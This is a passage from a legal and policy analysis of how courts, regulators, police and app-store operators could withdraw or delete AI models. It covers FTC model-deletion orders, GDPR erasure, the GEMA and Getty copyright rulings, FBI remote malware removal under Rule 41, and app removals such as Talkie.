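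The order also has to match the legal wrong. If the assistant falsely described someone as a criminal, that person might get an injunction against repeating the statement, which the company could try to carry out with a filter. Such a claim would hardly justify deleting the whole model from every user's laptop. Someone who sued because the model gave dangerous instructions could make a stronger case for removal, particularly if the filters kept failing.

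Even a successful order would miss offline devices and weights that users had saved elsewhere, as the estimate of copies left after an update showed. The company wouldn't normally be in contempt over those copies if it had done everything the order required and couldn't reach them.

### Suing the developer of a free-standing model

If the competitor instead sued OpenAI over gpt-oss-120b, a court could order much the same steps that the European Commission could request under the AI Act, such as taking down the official files and publishing a warning. If the court also ordered OpenAI to delete the copies on people's computers, OpenAI could defend itself against a contempt charge by arguing that it had no way to delete them. That defense would be weaker if OpenAI had published the weights after learning of the lawsuit, in order to put them out of the court's reach.

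Persuading users would be harder than it was with Morpheus, because StreamCast could display a message inside the old program, while a weights file can't display anything and the program that runs it often comes from someone else. OpenAI could put a notice on the download page, but a lawyer who downloaded the model a year ago and runs it offline has no reason to visit that page again.

The competitor might also sue the people who use the model. Under American patent law, using a patented invention without permission is infringement, so a business that runs the model could face its own injunction. A claimant would probably sue large companies, which are easy to find and can pay, because tracking down thousands of hobbyists would cost far more than the claimant could recover from them. Someone who only keeps or runs the file may not be infringing copyright, however, unless the weights contain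 a copy of the protected work.

A hobbyist who had independently posted a compressed version of gpt-oss-120b would be in much the same position as a Pirate Edition programmer with no link to LimeWire. An injunction against OpenAI wouldn't bind that person, and the compressed file would have a different hash from the one in the order. If the developer were foreign, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, the claimant might not even get the official files removed. An American judge could threaten the company's American assets and business, but a developer with little to lose in the United States could leave the download page up. Foreign courts are generally reluctant to enforce another country's injunctions.

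## Orders to destroy models built on unlawful data

Unlike the injunctions against EchoStar and LimeWire, which concerned what their products did, a destruction order concerns how a company made its product. If the company trained a model on data it had no right to use, the order requires it to delete the model as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used this remedy, which American writers also call algorithmic disgorgement, in 2019. Such an order can cover a harmless program that sorts holiday photos if its developer had no right to use the pictures it was trained on, but it can't cover a model that helps people write malware if the developer obtained all the training data lawfully.

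Deleting only the data would leave the company with most of what it gained, because a trained model works without the data. It could also leave people's information exposed, because a model can reproduce some of its training data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites Google researchers who got ChatGPT to repeat more than 10,000 pieces of its training data word for word.

### The FTC's orders

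Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to train face-recognition software. The FTC alleged that it misled customers about their control over this use and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, a 2021 settlement, gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. The company also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which FTC staff could check by interviewing employees and demanding records. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had deleted the models, according to the law firm Mintz.

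The second well-known case, in 2022, involved WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company collected the children's personal information without their parents' consent (Akin Gump, *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*, 2022). The deletion clause was almost identical to Everalbum's.

In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled FTC allegations that it had used a biased face-recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photos, the videos and any models derived from them, and banned it from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

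The FTC put similar clauses into several later orders, including two against the location-data companies Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. But these cases ended in settlements, so the FTC has never had to defend the remedy in court. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's power to seek permanent injunctions is probably a sufficient legal basis for it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't use that power to make companies pay back money, but left it free to seek orders about future conduct. Deleting a model prevents its future use.

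The FTC seems to have become less keen on deletion orders since then. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The same day the FTC filed a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had passed about three million users' photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement bans misleading users about their data (Bloomberg Government, *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection*, 2026) and carries no financial penalty. In June the FTC ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach that exposed more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

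### Copies in other companies' hands

Everalbum had developed its face recognition partly for business customers, but the order against it contained no clause about copies the company had already supplied. Like an injunction, the order bound only the company and people working with it.

Rite Aid's order also extended to third parties, which Cybersecurity Law Report's *FTC’s Rite Aid Order* describes as new. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to identify everyone outside government who had received the photos, the videos or any model derived from them. It then had to send each recipient the complaint and the order, instruct them to delete the material and demand written confirmation. It had to forward any replies to the FTC within ten days.

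A recipient who ignored Rite Aid's letter would not normally have violated the order, so the FTC would have needed a new case. But a company that has read the complaint can no longer claim ignorance, and many would rather delete a model than defend it. After the OkCupid settlement, Clarifai deleted the photos and the models trained on them, although the FTC hadn't accused it of anything. It certified the deletion on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

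This approach depends on knowing who the recipients are. A company that sells a writing assistant through customer accounts could email every customer or send an update. OpenAI has no comparable list of the people who have gpt-oss-120b. Wilf-Townsend points out that an order for Meta to delete its Llama model would not reach the millions of copies other people hold.

The wording "in whole or in part" covers altered copies, such as a compressed model or one that a company has trained further, even though their hashes have changed. It might also cover a new model trained on the old one's answers, as DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on R1's output, but no court has decided this.

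### A test for when to delete

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's formula a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful document in the training data is enough to require the model's destruction. By his calculation, the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of the text reportedly used to train GPT-4, yet if copying them had been unlawful, OpenAI would have to destroy the whole model. Anyone with a claim over one blog post could then threaten a company's main asset and demand a settlement far larger than the harm.

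The usual comparison with disgorgement doesn't support this result. In ordinary disgorgement, a wrongdoer gives up the profit that came from the wrong and no more. Wilf-Townsend therefore proposes that judges and agencies begin with **proportionality**, by estimating roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, as was probably true of Everalbum, deletion is likely to be appropriate. If not, they should consider three further matters:

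- **Culpability.** A company that knowingly broke the law deserves less protection than one that relied on a supplier's assurances.
- **Balance of hardships.** The court compares the harm from keeping the model with the harm from destroying it, including effects on the public.
- **Alternative remedies.** A filter, further training or a fee for each infringing output may be enough.

He compares the second of these with cases about buildings that extend onto a neighbour's land. Judges often let such a building stand and award the neighbour money if the builder made an honest mistake, the intrusion is small and demolition would be expensive. They are much less forgiving if the builder knew the building would cross the boundary.

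His proposal isn't binding, but it builds on the four-part injunction test that American courts already use, so a judge could adopt it without new legislation.

### Applying the test to a million innocent users

If the writing assistant had a million users and 1% of its model's training text came from stolen medical letters, proportionality would count against deleting the model, because the assistant would draft emails almost as well without the letters. Culpability would also count against deletion if the company had bought the letters from a broker who promised in writing that they were lawful. The answer might change if engineers had warned their managers that the letters looked stolen and the managers had used them anyway.

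Much then depends on whether the model can repeat the letters. If users can get it to reveal a named patient's diagnosis, the patients face a continuing harm that money can't undo. The users have done nothing wrong, and some will have built the assistant into their work. But their loss would be fairly small if the company could send them a model retrained without the letters. In that case, their interests are a reason to delay the withdrawal by a few months, but only a weak reason to let them keep the old model indefinitely.

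Instead of destroying a model, a company can add filters or train it further, which reduces the chance that the model will repeat particular material but rarely eliminates it. Wilf-Townsend reports that current methods for making a model "unlearn" particular data are imperfect and can damage its other abilities. A judge might accept a filter on a hosted model, because the company can watch for failures and fix them.

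The user of a free-standing copy can remove the filter, and the company can't delete the model. Wilf-Townsend argues that an order that would not stop the harm is harder to justify, but that it also seems unfair to let a developer benefit from having spread the model so widely. He suggests damages as one option and concedes that individual lawsuits may be unable to deal with open-weight models at all. Counting users as innocent third parties creates a related problem, because the faster a company distributes an unlawful model, the stronger its argument for keeping it. A court could reduce the incentive to distribute quickly by giving little weight to users who joined after the company learned of the unlawful data.

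### Erasure under European data-protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), national authorities in Europe can order an organisation, without a settlement, to erase personal data it has processed unlawfully. Whether they can order it to erase a model on this ground depends partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued that language models don't store personal data, because their weights record relationships between fragments of words rather than information about identifiable people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, was more cautious that December in Opinion 28/2024. It said a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could use the model to identify people in the training data, or extract their data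 by asking it questions. Authorities must judge each model separately. Because anyone can attack an open-weight model with any method, it will tend to face a harder test than a model available only to a company's employees.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine it, temporarily limit use of the model or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the Board says, the authority can consider ordering erasure of the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. The rule is milder than the FTC's formula in that, if the developer later makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation and the unlawful training doesn't by itself make later use unlawful.

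A developer that has to erase personal data must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For published weights, that probably means a notice on the download page, which most people who have downloaded the weights will never see.

The GDPR applies more directly to businesses that adopt someone else's model. A law firm that runs Qwen 3 on client files is itself a "controller", meaning it decides why and how to process personal data. According to the Board, such a firm should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer built the model unlawfully. It should ask where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The depth of the inquiry depends on the risk to the people concerned, so a small firm is not expected to audit Alibaba's training data. But if a regulator had publicly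 condemned the model, the firm would struggle to justify using it further.

The authority could also order the firm itself to stop using the model or erase any personal data in it. If the firm ignored the order, it could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission cannot issue such an order under Article 93 of the AI Act.

The GDPR exempts processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so a regulator couldn't order a hobbyist to erase a copy of a model that he uses only at home, for example to plan holidays. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish woman who had published information about her colleagues on a public website. A hobbyist who posts a compressed model for anyone to download would probably lose the exemption for the same reason, if the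 file contains personal data. The developer can't rely on its customers' exemption.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

Copyright could provide a way to reach individuals who have downloaded a model. If a weights file contains a protected song, everyone who downloads the file also copies the song, and the copyright owner may be able to have those copies destroyed. If the file contains no copy, the copyright owner can still object to how the developer trained the model or to what it produces, but has a much weaker claim to the files on other people's computers. Courts in Munich and London considered whether a model's weights contain copies of protected works within a week of each other in November 2025.

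In Munich, the music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. It did so without deceptive prompting (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The lyrics were long and the match was close, so the court ruled out coincidence and concluded that the model contained them. According to CMS, it didn't matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could produce them in recognisable form. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* compares this with earlier rulings on digitised and compressed works, which also look nothing like the originals when stored. OpenAI relied on a copyright exception for text and data mining. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied the exception to the preparation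 of training material, but not to the memorisation of lyrics in the model.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial Getty had dropped its main claim, leaving one for secondary infringement, which Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* describes as aimed at "downstream dealings" such as importing infringing goods. Getty argued that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" because making them in Britain would have infringed copyright, though it didn't argue that they contained its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing copy but held that it "must be a copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI*). The claim failed because the evidence was that the weights had never stored any of Getty's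 pictures.

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested because the facts differed. The model in the Munich case reproduced the disputed works, while both sides in Smith's case accepted that the model did not contain the works at issue. A British judge might well find that a model that reproduces lyrics on request contains a copy of them.

Neither case is settled. OpenAI decided to appeal, and Preiss and Hersey expected the appeal to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, 2025). Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was "both novel and important" and could affect software in general, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright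 questions*.

### What copyright owners could have destroyed

The Munich court granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure of information and damages. German copyright law also allows a copyright owner to demand the destruction of unlawful copies that an infringer owns or possesses, unless this would be disproportionate. The court must consider other people's legitimate interests. GEMA's case concerned hosted models, so ChatGPT's users had no copies of the models to destroy. If an open-weight model recited the same lyrics, GEMA could try to apply the Munich reasoning to every copy in Germany, including compressed versions that still contained the lyrics.

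A claimant would first have to find the people who hold copies of the model. A private user might also rely on the German exception for private copying, which doesn't apply if the source is obviously unlawful. That defence would be weaker after a well-publicised final judgment against the model. A court might still think it excessive to destroy an entire model over a few songs, particularly if the developer offered a version that no longer reproduced them.

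If Getty won its appeal, the downloadable model would face more legal risk than the hosted one, which would be unusual. Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that people in Britain import the weights only when they download them. Users of the web version send requests to servers abroad, so the ruling presumably wouldn't cover that version, and Stability could avoid the ruling by offering only the web version. A British business with a downloaded copy could have to hand it over for destruction. But the rules on importing and possessing infringing copies mainly target business use, and generally wouldn't apply to a person who kept the same file at home for private purposes.

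American courts may order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models on this basis, but the remedy is discretionary, and a judge would apply the usual test for injunctions. The court in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) had an obvious opportunity to decide whether weights are copies, because the case concerned Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Taylor Wessing found no analysis of the question in the ruling, which Meta won largely because the plaintiffs hadn't proved harm to the market for their books.

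Copyright owners may prefer payment to the destruction of a model. GEMA has said it wants licence fees for both training and output, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not its models.

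## Police removal of software from private computers

Police have deleted programs from thousands of private computers without asking the owners. The programs were malware, which hackers had installed without the owners' knowledge, so hardly anyone wanted to keep them. Unlike a compulsory update, this method doesn't need the supplier's cooperation. But the police must be able to send commands to the program, and in the United States they rely on a warrant rule that the courts wrote to deal with hacking.

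### The PlugX operation

PlugX lets hackers control other people's Windows computers and steal files from them. The FBI believes the version in this case belonged to Mustang Panda, a hacking group paid by the Chinese government. This version spread through USB sticks, and infected computers contacted a single server for instructions.

The French security company Sekoia gained control of that server in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Sekoia's researchers found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, but they worried about the legal challenges a mass clean-up could bring, The Record reported. In April 2024 the company instead invited national authorities to decide whether to disinfect computers in their own countries (The Stack, *PlugX*).

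The US Justice Department obtained its first warrant that August. According to the department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, when an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and its French partners had the server request the computer's internet address. If the address was American, the server sent the delete command, and PlugX removed its own files and start-up settings. The FBI had tested the command and told the judge that it left legitimate files alone. The warrant didn't let agents read or copy the owner's documents.

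Infected computers kept appearing, so the FBI repeatedly requested new two-week warrants. By the time the ninth expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but these figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because one computer can use several addresses and several computers can share one.

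Owners heard about the deletion afterwards, if at all. The FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025 because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change PlugX. It planned to send the warrant to internet providers, ask them to pass it on to the affected customers, and post a public notice on its website.

Sekoia had also developed a way to clean USB sticks plugged into an infected computer, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the campaign mostly used the simpler delete command because it was less intrusive. An infected stick could therefore reinfect a cleaned computer with PlugX. Outside the United States, 22 countries expressed interest in active disinfection and ten took part, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor's office. The server sent 59,475 delete commands to 5,539 addresses, about 11 per address, so the number of commands is a poor measure of how many computers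 were cleaned.

### Programs that police disabled or cut off

The US government was more cautious in 2011, when it acted against Coreflood, a program that criminals used for bank fraud. It sued the unknown operators and obtained a civil restraining order and then an injunction, which let the FBI use a substitute server to send Coreflood a command to stop running. Barry Greene, whose non-profit ran the substitute server, told Krebs on Security (2011) that officials "didn't want to do the uninstall, just exit". Coreflood stayed on the disk and would start again once the server was switched off. Krebs on Security also reported that the FBI sent about 19,000 uninstall commands, but only to the computers of 24 victims who had agreed in writing.

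Infections in the United States still fell by nearly 90%. The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* says this happened because Coreflood could no longer update itself to avoid antivirus software and because victims who received a warning removed it. Stopping a program for a few weeks can therefore be enough to get it removed if the computers' owners don't want it. People who had deliberately installed an AI model would probably restart it.

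In May 2023 the FBI permanently disabled Snake, a Russian intelligence service's spying program, on eight American computers. It sent commands that appeared to come from Snake's operators and made the program overwrite vital parts of itself. The FBI had asked earlier victims for help, with mixed results. Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* reports that one had declined to let agents monitor its computers, another had refused to cooperate, and a third had closed down and thrown its computer away. After the operation, the Justice Department warned that the FBI had not fixed the security holes or removed other malware, and that the Russians could get back in with stolen passwords.

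The Qakbot operation that August was much larger. Qakbot had infected about 700,000 computers worldwide, including 200,000 in the United States, and its operators sold ransomware gangs access to them. In its warrant application, the Justice Department (2023) called the FBI's file an "Uninstaller" but said its purpose was to "untether" computers from the criminals' network. The file would not remove any ransomware Qakbot had already installed.

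Two operations in 2026 also left the hackers' programs in place or had none to delete. In April the FBI sent commands to home and small-office routers whose settings Russian military intelligence had changed to steal passwords. According to the Justice Department, the commands collected evidence, restored the proper settings and blocked the hackers' way in. Owners could undo the changes by resetting the router. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the operation involved thousands of routers, whose owners didn't know about it beforehand.

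On 31 August the security company CrowdStrike, working with police in several countries, cut off more than 15,000 computers from the network that controlled Sality, malware dating from 2003. The network had no central server to take over, because infected computers passed instructions to one another. CrowdStrike sent them false lists of contacts until they were disconnected, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Sality remained on the computers, and the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes plans for internet providers to help owners remove it.

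### The warrant rule

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure sets out how federal agents get search warrants. A judge could normally issue one only for property in the judge's own district. The Justice Department complained that, because there are 94 districts, a large network of infected computers could require 94 simultaneous applications. The courts' rule-making body agreed, and Rule 41(b)(6)(B) took effect in December 2016 after an attempt in Congress to block it failed.

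Under this rule, one magistrate judge can authorise agents to remotely search computers across the country and "seize or copy" information on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) identifies two conditions. Agents must be investigating a violation of the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that forbids damaging computers, and the target computers must have been "damaged without authorization" and be in at least five districts. The Act counts impairing a system's integrity as damage, and in a 2023 application to clean hijacked routers, the Justice Department argued that the presence of unauthorised malware met that definition.

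The rule doesn't mention deletion. Agents who delete a program may have nothing afterwards, unlike agents who seize a gun. The router application contains the government's fullest argument that deletion counts as seizure. It cites *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which the Supreme Court defined a seizure as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property. In that case an agent had destroyed a little white powder while testing it for cocaine, and the Court treated this as affecting the owners' possession. The government added that the hackers had made the routers instruments of crime, which agents may seize to prevent further crimes even if the owner is innocent. It also described the malware on the routers as evidence.

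This argument shows more convincingly that agents need a warrant to delete software than that Rule 41 allows a judge to grant one. Bloomberg Law's *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* objected to a 2021 operation in which the FBI deleted hackers' code from hundreds of Microsoft email servers. Its main objection was that the FBI had used a search-warrant rule when its primary purpose was removal. Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* defended the operation by comparing the code to armed bombs that a gang had planted on private land, which police would make safe without waiting for each landowner's permission.

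Magistrate judges have repeatedly accepted the government's view that the rule permits deletion, but they hear only from the government before they decide. Computer owners learn of the warrant later and have little reason to fight for the return of malware. No appeals court appears to have decided the question.

### Privacy and mistakes

Before the rule changed, critics argued that a single warrant for thousands of computers would breach the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* records the rule-makers' reply that they were only changing which judge could hear a warrant application and would leave the constitutional questions to later cases. The FBI has since answered that only an infected computer can process a command written for PlugX or Snake, so the method itself identifies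 the right machines.

Critics also feared that badly written government code could destroy people's data or spread to other computers. The FBI says it tests its commands first, and in several cases it used commands already in the malware. MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped with testing for the 2026 router operation. Owners still can't easily check the results. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) accepted that the FBI had probably handled Qakbot honestly, but raised the concern that courts had approved a method that agents could later abuse without the victims finding out.

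The rule requires only "reasonable efforts" to notify owners. When critics called this too weak, the rule-makers answered that a search of a house doesn't guarantee actual notice either, since agents can leave the warrant behind. According to The Washington Times (2019), the Justice Department told members of Congress in 2016 that agents who measured the size of a network of infected computers could not lawfully search "related private files" on those computers.

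### Which AI copies the rule would cover

Criminals could release a program that contains a small AI model, breaks into computers and copies itself from one to the next. Because the owners haven't agreed to this, each computer would be "damaged" in the same sense as one infected with PlugX. If the program had spread to five districts, a judge could probably issue a warrant to delete it, including the model's weights.

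To remove the program, the FBI would need a way to reach the copies on users' computers. If the program received commands from a server, agents could try to take over the server, as happened with the PlugX malware. A program that made its own decisions might not accept outside commands. Agents would then have to break into each computer through a security flaw, which is riskier than using a command the program already accepts.

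A warrant would also have to distinguish the criminals' files from the owner's. If the program had downloaded Qwen 3 onto the computer of a lawyer who already had a copy, the two weights files could be identical, but the warrant would justify deleting only the copy the criminals had put there.

The lawyer's own copy falls outside Rule 41(b)(6)(B), even if the government considers the model dangerous, because installing software on purpose doesn't damage a computer without authorisation. Gemini Nano in Chrome is less obvious, since many users never asked for it. But they had agreed to let Google update the browser, so a prosecutor would struggle to call the model unauthorised.

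A copy that a user chose to install wouldn't fall under this part of the rule even if the user committed a crime with it. If someone used Qwen 3 to hack a hospital, the damaged computers would be the hospital's. Agents could get an ordinary warrant to seize the hacker's laptop as an instrument of the crime. If the hacker had used technology to hide the laptop's location, another part of Rule 41 would allow a remote search. Either kind of warrant would require evidence against that particular person or machine, so agents couldn't use it to withdraw a model from everyone who has it.

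The technical obstacle is just as serious. The FBI could find computers infected with PlugX because the malware contacted a server, and could delete it by sending it a command. A free-standing copy of a model doesn't contact a server or accept remote commands, so agents would have to search disks for the weights. That would be much closer to looking through private files than anything the malware warrants allowed.

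### What a new law would need

Congress would have to pass a new statute before police could remotely delete models that people had chosen to install. Proposals to expand the government's powers against malware would not allow this. The International Cybercrime Prevention Act, a bill that the Congressional Research Service describes, would have let prosecutors seek injunctions against hacking that damaged at least 100 computers in a year, but only if the damage was unauthorised.

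The new statute would need a different reason for removal. Congress could make possession of certain models a crime, or let a court order deletion after the government had proved that a model was too dangerous to keep. The statute should also expressly permit deletion, to avoid disputes over the meaning of "seize", and specify how far agents may search a disk and whether they may delete derivatives. It would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, and a record that someone once downloaded a file is weak evidence that they still have it.

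Notice would be harder to arrange than in the PlugX case, where the FBI kept the operation secret from hackers and the owners would presumably have welcomed it. An owner who wanted to keep a model could save a copy if warned beforehand, as with a deletion by update, but would lose the file without a hearing if told only afterwards. As a compromise, police could be allowed to lock the file first and delete it only after the owner had a chance to object.

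A statute could let police break into online computers through security flaws to remove the program, but it would not enable them to send commands to an offline laptop. Police who relied on these flaws would also have a reason to keep them secret instead of getting them fixed, which would leave everyone's computers easier to attack.

Japan has a law that depends less on how software got onto a computer. In May 2025 its parliament amended the Police Duties Execution Act to let specially appointed officers act against computers involved in cyberattacks. The need must be urgent, with a risk of serious harm to people or property. The officers can order the person who manages the computer to take steps such as deleting a program, or take those steps themselves over the internet. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, but in an emergency they can report to it afterwards.

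Under this law, Japanese police could probably delete an open-weight model that someone in Japan was using to attack hospitals, even if that person had installed it deliberately. The police would still have to find the computer and get into it. A lawyer in Japan who used the same model only to summarise contracts could keep it, because the lawyer's computer would not be used in an attack.

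## App stores, model hubs and licence terms

Apple, Google and Microsoft already have a way into most phones and computers, whereas police who want to delete a program have to find a way into each one. The companies make the operating systems, and their app stores and security services regularly connect to the devices. So far, authorities have mostly asked them to remove apps from sale, which leaves installed copies in place. Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face have no connection to a model once someone has downloaded it, so some developers have tried to keep control through the licence.

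### Removing a listing, blocking a program and deleting it

When Apple or Google removes an app from its store, people can no longer install or update it from there. Copies already on phones stay there and keep working as long as they are compatible with the operating system and any servers they need are still running. Removal matters even less on computers, because people install many programs straight from the developer's website.

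An operating-system maker can also leave a program on the device but stop it from starting. Apple can do this by revoking the signing certificate that identifies the program's developer. In January 2019 it revoked a certificate it had issued to Facebook for apps used inside the company. Facebook had used the certificate to distribute an app that monitored people's phones, and it paid those people, some of them teenagers, to let it do so. The monitoring app stopped working on iPhones, and so did the apps that Facebook's employees used for things like lunch menus. Apple restored the certificate the next day.

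Macs make a similar check. In October 2020 HP accidentally revoked the credentials for some of its older printer software, and Macs blocked it and warned users that it would damage the computer. Windows will usually run a program without a valid certificate after showing a warning. Blocking on Windows therefore depends more on security software, which compares files with a frequently updated list of known threats and quarantines any that match.

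Deletion removes the program or file from the device, as Amazon did when it removed *1984* from customers' Kindles in 2009. In March 2011 Google found 58 malicious apps in its Android store that had been downloaded to about 260,000 devices. It removed the apps from the store, deleted them remotely from the devices and sent out a tool to undo the apps' changes. Google's Play Protect service can now disable or remove a harmful app even if the user installed it from outside the store, though the user can turn the service off.

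Blocking a chat program wouldn't stop its user from opening the same weights in another one. Security software could do more, because it examines data files too. Microsoft could add the hash of gpt-oss-120b's weights to the blocklist used by Windows' built-in antivirus program, and Windows computers would quarantine exact copies when they next scanned the disk. This is probably the closest thing to a recall of free-standing copies. But it would miss compressed versions, and owners could exclude a folder from the scan or switch to Linux.

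In 2013 malware called Sefnit installed Tor, a legitimate anonymity program, on a very large number of Windows computers, and Microsoft used its security software to remove the copies Sefnit had added. Scanning for a file that people had chosen to keep would be far more controversial. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones against a list of known child-abuse images before the phones uploaded them to iCloud. Critics feared that governments would demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

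### What authorities have obtained from app stores

In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps that could make fake nude pictures of real people. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026), eight were in Apple's store and five in Google's, and they were advertised mainly as face-swapping tools. Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography and gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply. Otherwise the city could seek civil penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

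Google said it had removed all five of its apps. Apple said it had removed three of its eight, was closing their developers' accounts, and had told the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. That leaves one of Apple's eight apps unaccounted for.

The demands TechSpot lists didn't include deleting the apps from people's phones, but Chiu's demand that the companies stop processing payments for the developers could still have affected installed copies. An app that sells images through Apple's payment system would lose its income from existing users, and its developer might decide the servers were no longer worth running.

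Chiu also asked for regular reviews to catch replacement apps, and many apps could serve as replacements. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes. Another 16 refused only some of the attempts. In December, Sherman (2026), a campaigner at the advocacy group UltraViolet, cited a Wired investigation that had found a network of over 400 apps that could be used this way (*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*). Sherman also complained that the stores still offered Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. In January, three US senators had sent Apple and Google a request, which had no legal force, to remove Grok and the social network X until Musk dealt with the sexual images that Grok was producing (Senator Ron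 Wyden's office's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

In October 2025, the US Justice Department demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, from its App Store. Apple did so the same day, although the department had not gone to court.

In the EU, the 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities order a website to remove references to a product that poses a serious risk, if nothing else would be effective. If the website refuses, the authorities can have access to the site restricted. These powers cover the listing rather than the copies on people's devices.

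### Apple's removal of Talkie

In November 2026, Apple removed the app Talkie from its App Store without a government order. Talkie, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, lets people chat and role-play with AI characters. It had 11 million monthly users, according to Sorace's *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (2026). ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had collected parents' accounts of sexually inappropriate conversations between the characters and children. Apple took the app down worldwide after the reporters asked it for comment, and cited sexual content as the reason, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

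*Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that copies of Talkie already on iPhones kept working after the removal. When Talkie disappeared from Apple's US store in 2024, people who had already downloaded it could also still use it (Chen, *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*). Roboin Blog (2026) found the same in August 2026 after the app whoo left the store.

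A child who already had Talkie on an iPhone could therefore continue the same conversations. Other children could still get the app from Google Play or use it on the web. MiniMax could presumably have ended the service for everyone by switching off its servers, but Apple's decision didn't require it to. The 2024 removal had lasted only until MiniMax released a new version in 2025.

### Legal risks for the companies

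In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects an online service from claims over material that other people supply. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) describes San Francisco's case as about payment systems, not content moderation, and Section 230 may be the reason for that focus. In a dispute over casino-style games, a federal judge in California ruled in 2022 that Section 230 did not protect Apple and Google from claims about processing players' payments.

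Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, and companies that provide tools for blocking it. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to Kaspersky, whose antivirus program had blocked software from an advertising company called Zango. In 2019 the same court held that the protection would not cover the security company Malwarebytes if it had blocked a rival's programs to harm competition. A security company that blocked an AI model because it was dangerous would have a good defence, but would probably have to explain its motives if it sold a competing model.

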